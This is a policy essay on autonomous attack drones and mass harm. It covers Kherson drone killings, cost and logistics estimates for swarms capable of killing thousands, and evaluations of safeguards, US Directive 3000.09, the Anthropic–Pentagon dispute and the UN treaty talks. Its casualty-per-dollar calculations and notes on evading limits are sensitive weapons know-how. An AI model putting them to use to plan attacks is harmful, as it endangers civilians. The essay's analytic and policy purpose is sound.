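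Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer in London, thought it showed only that they could have done so. Inspecting the wreckage might not settle this, since a Kargu-2 looks the same either way.

STM, the manufacturer, advertised an "autonomous hit" capability and face recognition, according to Russell's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022). After the UN report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. A company has reasons to exaggerate in its advertising and to backtrack after a UN investigation, so both statements are weak evidence of what the drone can do.

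In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell states as fact that the drones "autonomously" hunted down the soldiers, which is more than the panel said. He also cites Libya when he warns that Kargus have reached non-state groups, although the forces that reportedly used them were fighting for a government the UN supported.

The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) argues that it is more useful to ask whether the drone could recognise someone who was wounded or surrendering than to search for the first person killed by a robot. That question matters for retreating soldiers. But even on the most alarming reading, these drones joined artillery in attacking an army, which is weak evidence of what thousands of them would do in a city.

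### Kherson

There is much better evidence that people have used cheap drones to kill civilians on purpose, but pilots flew those drones. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity in Ukraine's Kherson region. Their drones had killed nearly 150 civilians and injured hundreds more since July 2024 in Kherson city and 16 other places along the Dnipro river, according to UN Geneva (2025). The Kyiv Independent reports that the commission drew on more than 300 videos, over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews.

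The operators watched live video from the drones' cameras and aimed at people who were plainly civilians, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2025). They dropped explosives on pedestrians, drivers, and ambulances that came for the wounded. Telegram channels linked to their units published hundreds of the videos. NDTV's *"Crimes Against Humanity"* (2025) quotes the commission as saying that this footage "leaves no doubt" about the operators' intent. The commission also investigated claims of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians but could not corroborate them, partly because Russia gave it no access.

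That October the commission widened its findings to three regions, where local authorities counted more than 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured by short-range drones in a year. The Macedonian site Meta.mk (2025), relaying The Guardian's account, adds that Russia has always denied targeting civilians. According to the Ukrainian outlet Babel (2026), the commission's chair said on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly that the toll from drones near the front had since risen.

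Kherson is the strongest evidence from a real war for those who fear intent more than error. The commission found a coordinated state policy, according to its press release (Ukraine Crisis Media Center, 2025). But Russia found the pilots it needed, which counts against the idea that a shortage of willing killers holds such policies back. The deaths in the first report also came to roughly one every two days, far below mass harm.

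### What removing the pilots would change

A pilot who flies ten missions a day flies 3,650 a year, so a hundred pilots could fly 365,000. If one mission in five killed one person, they would kill 73,000 people. Russia has many more than a hundred drone pilots, yet its drones killed a few hundred civilians a year in these regions, so a shortage of pilots can't have kept the number down.

Other factors limited the number of deaths. The pilots also had soldiers to attack. Many residents left, and those who stayed waited for overcast days to go out or walked under trees. The commission also found that the attacks were meant to drive people from the area, which can be done without killing most of them. Software flying the same drones under the same orders might not have killed many more people.

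Autonomy would make the biggest difference to speed. A hundred pilots each flying ten missions a day would need ten days to fly 10,000 missions, and people would know to stay inside after the first day. Ten thousand drones without pilots could all arrive within the same hour. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kallenborn pointed out that nobody can follow 50 drones through a battle the way a security guard can watch 50 video feeds of empty corridors. He added that if drones share information, one drone's false identification could spread to 10,000 others.

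Removing the pilot also removes the radio link, which defenders can jam or trace. Some drones in Ukraine already avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but each still needs someone to fly it.

An attacker who automated the drones would lose the pilot's ability to change his mind. Dima Olifirenko, a 22-year-old from Kherson, told The Guardian that he heard a drone as his bus pulled in, and expected it to follow the bus because drones there usually did. But it stayed after the bus left, and he survived the explosion with shrapnel wounds to his face. A program could also let the bus go, but only if somebody had decided beforehand how it should rank targets.

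### Thousands of drones a day

Ukraine's General Staff counted 6,385 Russian "kamikaze" drones on 26 October 2026, according to the Bulgarian site Fakti (2026). At that rate Russia would use 2.3 million in a year. This is one side's count of its enemy's drones on a single day, but earlier official claims are similar in scale. President Zelensky said Ukraine had made 2.2 million drones in 2024, and President Putin said Russian forces had received over 1.5 million.

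Forecasters did not expect drones to be used in such numbers. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke cite a 2019 estimate that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. By Ukraine's count, Russia now uses three times as many in a day. The estimate probably covered larger, more expensive aircraft and missed the cheap ones, which turned out to matter more.

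Choussat (2026) puts the price of a small drone with explosives at $500. At that price, a year's supply at the October rate would cost about $1.2 billion. He also attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drones, although only a "scant few" get past the defences.

Neither army publishes a hit rate that outsiders can check. Researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight had raised success rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. If she is right, the software makes each drone about five times as likely to succeed.

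But in that arrangement the pilot still picks the target, and the software only keeps the drone on course if the signal fails. Such a drone is closer to a guided missile like the AMRAAM than to a weapon that searches a street for victims. The factories needed for mass harm therefore already exist, as does software that can follow a person, but nobody has publicly shown a large fleet that can find and kill people by itself while others try to stop it. Corporate events now routinely include displays of more than 3,000 drones flying in formation, but a central computer controls them and nobody is trying to shoot them down.

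### Ten billion drones

Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, an unreviewed manuscript from 2018, tried to work out what it would take to kill everyone. He put the world's population at around 10 billion (it was under 8 billion) and assumed that each drone destroys itself to kill one person. Small drones with cameras then cost $30, so the fleet would cost

10,000,000,000 × $30 = $300 billion.

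This estimate assumes that every drone works and has already reached its victim, and it ignores defences. Turchin thought even a superpower could not afford the sum, but the United States spends far more than that on its armed forces every year.

The $30 price is a weaker point than the total, because it bought a drone with no weapon and about ten minutes of battery life. At $500 each, the fleet would cost $5 trillion. If one drone in four succeeded, an attacker would need four times as many, which would cost $20 trillion.

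Turchin expected prices to fall. He assumed a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on one such weapon, which allows $10 per drone. He estimated that making a thousand times as many drones would cut the cost of each to a seventh, about $1.30, which is an 18% fall every time output doubles. Ukraine and Russia have since bought drones by the million, and an armed one still costs hundreds of dollars, although it is larger and carries more than the drone Turchin had in mind.

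Delivery would be at least as hard. A drone with a ten-minute battery can travel only 1 or 2 kilometres. Turchin calculates that a billion 100-gram drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which only large cargo ships could carry, and he estimates that ten billion would be needed. He suggested that tiny fuel engines might give small drones a range of 1,000 kilometres. He also repeats a mistaken claim that 50 billion poison-carrying robots of 200 micrograms each would fit in a suitcase, when they would weigh 10 tonnes.

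He turned the usual objections to his scenario into conditions that would all have to hold.

| Turchin's condition | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A drone costs less than $10, perhaps less than $1 | An armed one costs about $500 |
| Drones can cover more than 1,000 km, perhaps on carriers | Large ones can, but small ones can't without a carrier |
| Drones outnumber their targets and get past defences | Many fail, even against soldiers in the open |
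| Superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, comes years after cheap miniature AI | Experts disagree about when it will come, if ever |
| An arms race, a world war, hacking or a mistaken command turns a huge fleet on civilians | States are racing to build fleets, mainly for use against armies |

Turchin put the chance that drones alone could cause human extinction at roughly 1%, but gave no calculation. The figure isn't absurd, since four independent conditions with a 30% chance each would all hold about 0.8% of the time, but each 30% would be another guess. The conditions are also linked, because an arms race would make drones cheaper. He thought drones were much more likely to add to the deaths in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

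### An army built on purpose and launched by mistake

Turchin's extinction scenario combines the two dangers. In an arms race, a state builds many more drones than it needs to defeat its enemy, because it expects a surprise attack and the enemy's defences to destroy most of them. He compares this with the Soviet nuclear arsenal, which he says was about 100 times larger than the Soviets would have needed against an undefended United States. The drones are meant to deter an attack, but somebody sends a wrong command or a hacker takes control, and they attack everyone. Turchin describes their program as three instructions: find a human, kill the human, repeat.

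A mistaken command can't kill more people than the fleet is able to kill, and that limit depends on what somebody deliberately built. An army that buys drones to destroy tanks and radars has no use for ten billion drones that hunt people.

If a wrong command launched drones with a range of 2 kilometres from a depot, they would kill only people near the depot. For the drones to reach people worldwide, crews would have to load them onto ships and aircraft and take them to every continent, and the order would have to go unquestioned for weeks. The simple limits that Turchin mentions, such as switching off after ten hours or staying inside a set area, would also have to fail.

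The scenario is more believable for a single city. A state might keep carriers loaded with drones within reach of an enemy's capital, much as nuclear powers keep missiles ready to fire, and a false alarm could trigger a launch before anyone had time to check the alarm. The accident would be far larger than any in the history of air defence, but a decision to threaten civilians would still have made it possible.

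### A million weapons in a container

Russell imagines a million weapons in one shipping container. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, he calls the scenario speculative and describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill someone at close range.

A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres and 27 tonnes. If a container held a million weapons, each could take up at most about 67 cubic centimetres and weigh at most about 27 grams, even without packaging. That is the volume of a cube about 4 centimetres on each side, and slightly more than the weight of an AA battery.

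The shoe-polish tin would fit, but it would have to be very light. The explosive leaves 24 grams for the motors, frame, battery, camera, computer and detonator. Aircraft this small exist. Turchin found an 11-gram toy quadcopter on sale for $40, and one version of the Black Hornet, a tiny helicopter soldiers use for scouting, weighs about 33 grams. Neither carries a weapon or hunts people by itself. Maas and colleagues doubt that drones of this kind could do much more than reconnaissance, because their power, range and payload are so limited.

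Computing may be the easier part. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, estimated in Lawfare that he could fit the computer, motion sensors and two phone cameras for such a weapon into a package the size of a sugar cube. Russell was more cautious in 2022, writing that full autonomy then needed a quadcopter about 50 centimetres across, although specialised chips could eventually reduce that to a few centimetres.

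The number of weapons that fit in a container depends heavily on their size. The Switchblade in this table is a small American attack drone that a soldier can carry, and the quadcopter is packed in a box 50 by 50 by 15 centimetres.

| Weapon | Space or weight for each | Number in one container |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's future weapon | 67 cm³ and 27 g | 1,000,000 |
| Switchblade | 2.7 kg | 10,000 by weight |
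| 50 cm quadcopter | 37.5 litres | About 1,800 |

A million drones of the size Russell described in 2022 would fill about 560 containers, so the image is wrong by a factor of more than 500. This would be a serious obstacle for a terrorist, but a state could ship them all in a small part of one ship, because the largest container ships can carry more than 10,000 containers of that size.

The drones would also need time to leave their containers. If 100 left each second, a million would take nearly three hours, long enough for people nearby to hear about the attack and go indoors.

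### Scharre's doubts and Russell's reply

In a December 2017 op-ed in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, Scharre called *Slaughterbots* science fiction. In the passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he accepts that the technology exists but lists four assumptions that he considers anywhere from questionable to "completely fanciful". They are that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there will be no effective defence against them, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

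Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine a few weeks later. They repeated Russell's argument about scale and added that factories were already mass-producing the Switchblade to attack people. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces part of their reply.

States now want small attack drones by the million, as Russell's group expected. Scharre was right that governments would not openly buy them as weapons of mass destruction, because they buy them to fight armies. But drones bought to fight armies can also be used against civilians. The pilots in Kherson did not need a special weapon to attack civilians; they used several models of small, cheap, short-range drones.

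The war provides evidence about defences for both sides. Choussat lists jamming, microwave weapons, missiles, automatic cannon, interceptor drones and nets among the things that stop drones. These defences stop most drones, but drones still cause most of the casualties, because an army that launches thousands a day can lose nearly all of them and still get many through. If defences stop 90% of drones, an attacker has to launch ten for each one that gets through. At $500 each, the ten cost $5,000, which is often less than the defender spends stopping nine of them. War on the Rocks warned that shooting down a thousand-dollar drone with a million-dollar missile is not cost-effective, and Choussat reports that over the Strait of Hormuz, the United States is now spending millions of dollars to intercept drones that cost tens of thousands each.

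Jamming would be much less useful against drones without remote pilots. It could stop the drones in a swarm from coordinating, but a drone that only has to find one person hardly needs to coordinate. Nets, guns and microwaves would work as well as they do against piloted drones.

Few cities have as many of these defences as soldiers at the front, but civilians can shelter indoors. If a tenth of the people in a city of a million are outdoors when a swarm arrives, at most 100,000 are easy to reach, and the number drops as people run inside. Three grams of explosive would do little damage to a brick wall. Turchin replies that a swarm could blast its way into buildings, and that people can't stay in their basements for more than a few days. An attacker would then need drones that could wait for days, or enough of them to keep sending more. Either would make the attack more expensive, but people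 who had to go out for water would still be exposed.

Scharre's third doubt has held up less well. He granted that terrorists already had access to the basic technology, and small groups have used it. In January 2018 militants attacked Russian bases in Syria with home-made drones. Russell counts 13 drones and Turchin 31, at about $200 each. Turchin reports millions of dollars in damage, but Russia claimed to have stopped every drone. Russell also mentions an attempt to kill Iraq's prime minister, and Iranian training for militants in adapting commercial drones. All of these cases involved few drones.

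Large coordinated drone attacks by terrorists remain hypothetical, and the nearest example was carried out by a state. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from lorries near air bases deep inside Russia and destroyed or damaged a number of bombers. The drones got past some of the best-defended airspace in the world because they took off close to their targets, which supports what Russell's group says about defences. But the operation had an intelligence service behind it and, according to Ukraine, took a year and a half to prepare. An attack with 10,000 drones would be 85 times as large. Scharre's doubt about terrorists looks sound for now, but it doesn't rule out such an attack by a government.

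### What a hundred thousand casualties would cost

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has estimated that a drone attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. According to Maas and colleagues, his estimate assumes that each drone costs $100, half of the drones succeed, and delivery doubles the total cost. The table begins with his assumptions, followed by variations on them.

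| Price per drone | Share that succeed | Drones needed | Cost, doubled for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 200,000 | $40 million |
| $500 | 50% | 200,000 | $200 million |
| $500 | 20% | 500,000 | $500 million |
| $500 | 2% | 5,000,000 | $5 billion |

At a price and success rate closer to those in the war in Ukraine, the attack would cost more than ten times what Aguirre thought. Good defences could raise the cost another tenfold, and the attacker would then need about as many drones as Russia would use in two years at its October rate. A large state could afford the attack in any of these rows. Every row doubles the price of the drones to cover delivery, which favours the attacker because it assumes that moving 500,000 drones into range of a city costs no more than making them.

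Nuclear weapons can do the same for similar money or less. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead and $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb, not counting the aircraft. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima killed at least 140,000 people, by the figure they use. They also cite a 1969 UN study that put the cost of causing civilian casualties at about $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological ones. They warn that these prices are badly out of date, but it is hard to imagine drones closing such a wide gap with biological weapons, since a small attack drone can strike only once and a disease can spread from its first victims to other people.

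The difference grows with the number of victims. The American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people. An attacker would need 1.4 billion drones to kill as many, if one drone in five succeeded and each success killed one person. Russia would take about 600 years to use that many drones at the October rate.

However, most states lack nuclear weapons because fissile material is hard to get, not because of the price. Other governments watch that material closely, whereas drone parts are sold openly. Turchin expects major powers to rely less on disease because it is so hard to control. Drones would be most useful to an attacker who has no nuclear weapons, or who wants to kill some of the people in a city and spare the rest.

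Maas and colleagues conclude that autonomous swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, which they define as a million deaths or more across several regions of the world. Their reasons include limits on production, the difficulty of delivery, the chance that someone would detect the preparations, political opposition, and the more destructive weapons that states already own. Evidence since then has weakened their argument about production. They anticipated this, noting that states facing an equal enemy might build far more drones and that the US Navy was studying "super swarms" of up to a million. They also considered giving each drone a bigger weapon so that it could kill dozens, but the supply of weapons would then become the limit.

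Their conclusion does not rule out mass harm, which starts at thousands of deaths and could happen in a single city. They accept that a swarm could kill as many people as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Drones can also harm a population without locating individual people. Maas and colleagues mention attacks on nuclear power stations and the use of drones to spread chemical or biological agents. Russia's waves of drones and missiles against Ukraine's energy system cut heat, power and water to millions of people last winter, when temperatures fell to minus 21 °C, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN Commission of Inquiry* (2026). The commission found that this was deliberate state policy and a crime against humanity. Because a heating plant stays in one place, a drone needs only its coordinates to hit it, so an attacker who relies on cold and illness to kill people has little need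 of a classifier.

Most of the barriers to a swarm attack protect people only from foreign governments. A state attacking one of its own cities would have no border to cross and would already control the air defences. It could bring the drones in by lorry, close the roads and continue the attack for weeks. Maas and colleagues name internal repression and genocide as cases that need more research. If each drone cost $500 and one in five killed one person, a government could kill 2,000 of its citizens with $5 million worth of drones.

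## Which safeguards address which danger

A government that planned to kill 2,000 of its citizens with $5 million worth of drones would want those drones tested, just as an army that hoped to spare civilians would. Tests show whether a weapon attacks the targets its owner chose, but not whether the owner should have chosen them. The dispute over error and intent therefore matters for policy, because a measure that prevents accidents may do nothing to stop a massacre, and may even make one more effective.

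The table gives rough judgements of nine measures that governments could adopt.

| Measure | Against error | Against an intended massacre | Who could evade it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability testing | Strong in the conditions tested | None, and may help the attacker | An army in a hurry | Outside testers, if the army admits them |
| Limits on area and time | Strong | Weak, because the attacker sets them | Whoever enters the coordinates | The weapon's logs, after the attack |
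| Self-deactivation | Moderate | None, and may help the attacker | A technician who removes the timer | Tests on samples from the stockpile |
| Human approval | Depends on the approver | Some, if approvers refuse | Anyone who can rewire the drone | Inspection of circuits and control stations |
| Staged software updates | Strong for faults that show quickly | None | An army under pressure | Update records |
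| Cap on fleet size | Strong | Strong | A state with drone factories | Counts of weapons, which are easy to hide |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Strong for people on foot, weaker for people in vehicles | Strong if it stops mass production | States outside the treaty, or anyone who changes the software | Factory inspections |
| Minimum size | None | Moderate | Makers of weapons just above the limit | A set of scales |
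| Controls on parts and exports | Little | Some against small groups, weak against states | Buyers of civilian parts | Sales and customs records |

### Testing and updates

An army can test a classifier by running it on labelled pictures and counting its mistakes. To be 95% confident that it wrongly marks fewer than one civilian in 10,000, testers must run it on pictures of about 30,000 civilians without a single mistake. They would then have to repeat the test in snow, at dusk and in other cities, because the networks that recognised vehicles well on familiar terrain failed on new terrain.

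An enemy can also create conditions that no tester thought of. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Russell mentioned researchers who made a program mistake a plastic turtle for a rifle by putting faint markings on it. An enemy with a copy of a weapon's software could print a pattern on a lamppost that made the weapon mistake it for a tank and attack it. Russell recommended large, realistic simulations in which a "red team" tries to put the software in difficult situations. He thought proportionality would be much harder to test than distinction, because how much civilian harm is justified depends on the whole military situation.

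Armies usually test their own weapons, and an army that is losing a war has a reason to cut the testing short. Outside testers would need access to the software and a set of images its makers had never seen. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in September 2026 that nothing in the UN experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

None of this would hinder someone who intends to commit murder. A better classifier would help the ruler in the earlier example pick out his opponents.

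Staged software updates limit how many drones receive a faulty version before somebody notices. They work best in peacetime, because an army whose enemy has just changed its camouflage may want to update every drone that night. They don't protect against whoever controls the updates, who could use a fast, secure connection to send every drone a new list of victims. Requiring two separate offices to approve each update would make such an attack harder for a hacker or a single officer, but not for a ruler who appoints the heads of both.

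### Limits on area and time

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the expert group that conducts the UN talks, called on states to limit the types of target a weapon may attack, how long and where it operates, and how many attacks it makes by itself. These limits closely match the causes of damage potential. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks 2% of civilians. If an army confines its drones to an airfield with 500 civilians nearby, the classifier will mark about 10 of them. Sending more drones won't change that number, provided each person's score stays the same. In a city of a million civilians, the classifier would mark about 20,000.

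The person who orders the attack also sets the drones' geographic limits. He could draw the boundary around one ethnic quarter, and a reliable boundary would keep the drones out of his supporters' streets. Inspectors could confirm in peacetime that the drones obey boundaries, but not what coordinates an officer would enter in a war. The weapon's logs might show those coordinates afterwards, if anyone kept them. Enemies can also send false navigation signals that lead drones outside their area.

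The draft also called for weapons that people can switch off in time, or that disable or destroy themselves. A drone that shuts down after ten hours can't kill a child who finds it a week later. It also can't kill the attacker's own soldiers when they move into the city, so a conqueror who wanted to keep the buildings would want the timer too.

Self-deactivation is easier to check than a boundary, because inspectors can test a sample. The same UN convention already sets such a standard for landmines scattered by aircraft or artillery. Under its 1996 rules, at least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If 10,000 drones barely met that standard, 1,000 could still be active after a month and 10 after four months. Drones with a short battery life would stop being dangerous sooner, unless they could land and wait.

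### Human approval and the air gap

Human approval catches fewer errors than armies hope, as the Patriot crews showed. Its value against a massacre depends on how many people must give it. If each approval takes 20 seconds, as some reportedly did for names Lavender produced, 56 people could approve 10,000 attacks in an hour while software did the flying. The attacker would then need dozens of willing people, more than the handful that Amodei fears but far fewer than 10,000 pilots. Approval also needs a working radio link, so defenders could stop the attack by jamming the link. Jamming could protect the victims, but the risk of it gives armies a reason to remove the approval requirement.

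The chair of the Lords committee asked Russell how inspectors could judge whether a weapon is autonomous when the difference might be only lines of code. Russell agreed that examining the code would not be enough, because the owner could reprogram every drone after the inspectors left. He suggested that a treaty require an "air gap" in piloted weapons, a physical separation between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, so that new software alone could not make the weapon autonomous. Inspectors would also compare the number of weapons with the number of piloting stations. A state with 100,000 drones and 50 stations would have trouble showing that it intended people to pilot them all.

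Somebody could still rewire the drones. If that took 15 minutes each, 20 people would need about three weeks to convert 10,000. The air gap would slow a plot and increase the number of people who knew about it. It works better for drones that fire a gun or drop a grenade than for drones that explode on contact, because software can set off the second kind by steering it into a person, without access to the firing circuit. For those drones, the separation would have to cover the steering too, which armies in Ukraine have begun giving to software to get past jamming.

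### Fewer weapons, or none that hunt people

A cap on fleet size limits deaths whatever the cause. If a state had only 1,000 single-use drones, each able to kill one person, they could kill at most 1,000 people, whether through a fault or an order. But armies at war would not accept so few. A state that could build drones as fast as Russia uses them in Ukraine could go from 1,000 to 10,000 in less than two days. Inspectors can count missiles in silos much more easily than quadcopters in sheds. The December draft called for limits on the number of attacks, but not on the number of weapons a state could own.

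A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would remove the weapons that people on both main sides fear. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed such a ban in its August 2026 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The ban would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people.

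Some of the ICRC's reasons concern error. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Other reasons concern intent, because police forces might adopt the weapons, and criminals or terrorists might acquire them. Anews reports a similar warning from the UN human rights office.

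Errors would continue under the ban, since a drone that hunts missile launchers may mistake a civilian lorry for one. The Patriots in Iraq were meant to shoot at missiles, but they killed three airmen. The ICRC would therefore also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Its example of a riskier target is a bus that carries soldiers temporarily before going back to carrying civilians. The bus may no longer be a lawful target by the time a weapon finds it.

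The hardest part would be telling a permitted drone from a prohibited one. A small drone that targets vehicles may differ from one that targets people only in its software, and Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that nobody could easily stop that software from spreading. He wanted a ban to apply to the physical weapon. But if armies are allowed to keep small autonomous drones to attack vehicles, they will also have the hardware to attack people.

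Controls on parts and exports would work earlier in the supply chain. Russell's model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors check that companies don't divert civilian chemicals into weapons. He thought a factory making millions of autonomous weapons would be very hard to hide, and that without a ban the weapons could become as cheap as landmines, which cost about £6. They might then spread as widely as the roughly 100 million AK-47 rifles outside government hands.

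The comparison with chemicals is imperfect because small motors, batteries and phone cameras have many ordinary uses. A seller may notice an unusual order for a chemical used in nerve agents, but an order for 40,000 drone motors could be for toys or farm equipment. Controls could keep a small group from buying finished weapons in bulk, but they would do little to stop a government that makes its own. They would also do little to prevent errors, and could lead to more of them if buyers who couldn't get good sensors used worse ones.

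### A minimum size and the precedent of 1868

In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. According to Russell's account in Issues in Science and Technology, they considered a ban on autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive charge. Such a ban would rule out swarms of tiny drones but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft.

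Russell cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as a precedent. Russia called the conference that produced it because a Russian engineer had designed a bullet that burst inside its victim, and Russian diplomats feared an arms race. The declaration banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell says the ban still holds, "at least approximately".

A minimum size would make it harder to move a huge swarm in secret. If the minimum were 5 kilograms, a shipping container that can carry 27 tonnes would hold at most 5,400 weapons, compared with the million that Russell imagined. A minimum size would also solve part of the inspectors' problem, because they could weigh a drone without reading its software.

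If states set the minimum weight at 400 grams, they would exclude Russell's tiny quadcopter but allow the Kargu-2, whose explosive alone weighs over a kilogram. Ten thousand Kargu-2s could still cause mass harm. A limit high enough to exclude them would also exclude autonomous versions of many small drones that armies now rely on.

A minimum drone size would not make errors less likely, and it might make each one worse. In the worst version of the earlier swarm example, 10,000 small drones killed 8,100 civilians. If the limit led the army to buy 2,000 larger drones that killed five people each, and the same share of the dead were civilians, they would also kill 8,100 civilians.

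Russell considers such a ban better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would lead people to accept machines deciding whom to kill, while a total ban would preserve the stigma against it. Manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would keep testing the limit, and a black market would probably develop. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. For example, armies may not use even irritant gases in war, although police in many countries may use them at home.

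Events since 1868 support his worry about pressure on the limit. Soldiers now use hand-held launchers to fire explosive grenades weighing about 230 grams, well under the 400-gram limit, although the rule against bullets that explode inside a person has held up much better. The limit was meant to prevent needless suffering, so its history is weak evidence of whether a weight limit can prevent mass killing.

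### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, is aimed at error. The department issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. One of its purposes is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which the directive defines to include unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

Under the 2023 text, developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and have clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off. After significant changes to the software, engineers must test it again to make sure the changes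 haven't weakened the safety features.

Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but they would need the reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

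The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack either. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do so by choosing where and when to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets.

These rules address many of Scharre's concerns about damage potential, although the Pentagon supervises its own compliance and can rewrite the directive. They give much less protection against a commander who orders a massacre. The directive requires users to obey the laws of war, so the order would be illegal, but a weapon that passed every test could still carry it out. If it killed only the people the commander had chosen, its attacks would not count as unintended engagements.

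### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same difference between error and intent appeared in a contract dispute in early 2026. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for all lawful purposes.

Amodei refused in a statement on 26 February. He argued that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical for national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but said they would need safeguards that did not yet exist.

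The Pentagon replied that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that law and policy already covered the matter. It also said a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. A separate law had also been used to designate the company, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation while the case over it continued.

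Amodei's argument about reliability becomes weaker as the models improve, and Russell objects to basing a campaign on accidents for the same reason. Better models would strengthen the fear in Amodei's January essay that a handful of people could command a drone army. A company that acted on that fear would need to keep its restriction even after its models had passed every test. The restriction would also apply only to the company's own products, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier.

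### What the UN talks produced

Governments have come closer to agreeing on error than on intent, but they have adopted no binding rule on either. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch. Officials from 96 countries then met in New York in May 2025. However, the weapons convention in Geneva works by consensus, and Human Rights Watch says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this to block negotiations on a treaty.

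Support for negotiations grew nonetheless. In September 2025, a group of 42 states called the draft text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating.

The final text that the experts agreed on 5 September 2026 defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded that a weapon's purpose or main function does not matter, so a state couldn't escape the definition by calling a drone defensive. A weapon apparently falls outside the definition if people have already picked a particular enemy formation for it to attack, but not if they have chosen only a category, such as tanks.

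The final text says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But it lost several safeguards against error. It no longer mentions reliability, predictability, explainability or traceability, or design and development. In August the ICRC had called the requirements for predictability and reliability essential. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by insisting on changes.

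In September the chair also removed a safeguard against the spread of these weapons, a paragraph on manufacturing and related issues, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. The December draft had said that states "shall refrain" from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons they could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the change. Armenia wanted the text to deal with transfers and the risk of weapons reaching the wrong users. The July draft already lacked the ban on weapons that target people.

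Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the review conference in November to begin negotiating a treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the agreed verb as "elaborate". The experts have until 2028, and Anews reports that they will also recommend whether the result should be binding.

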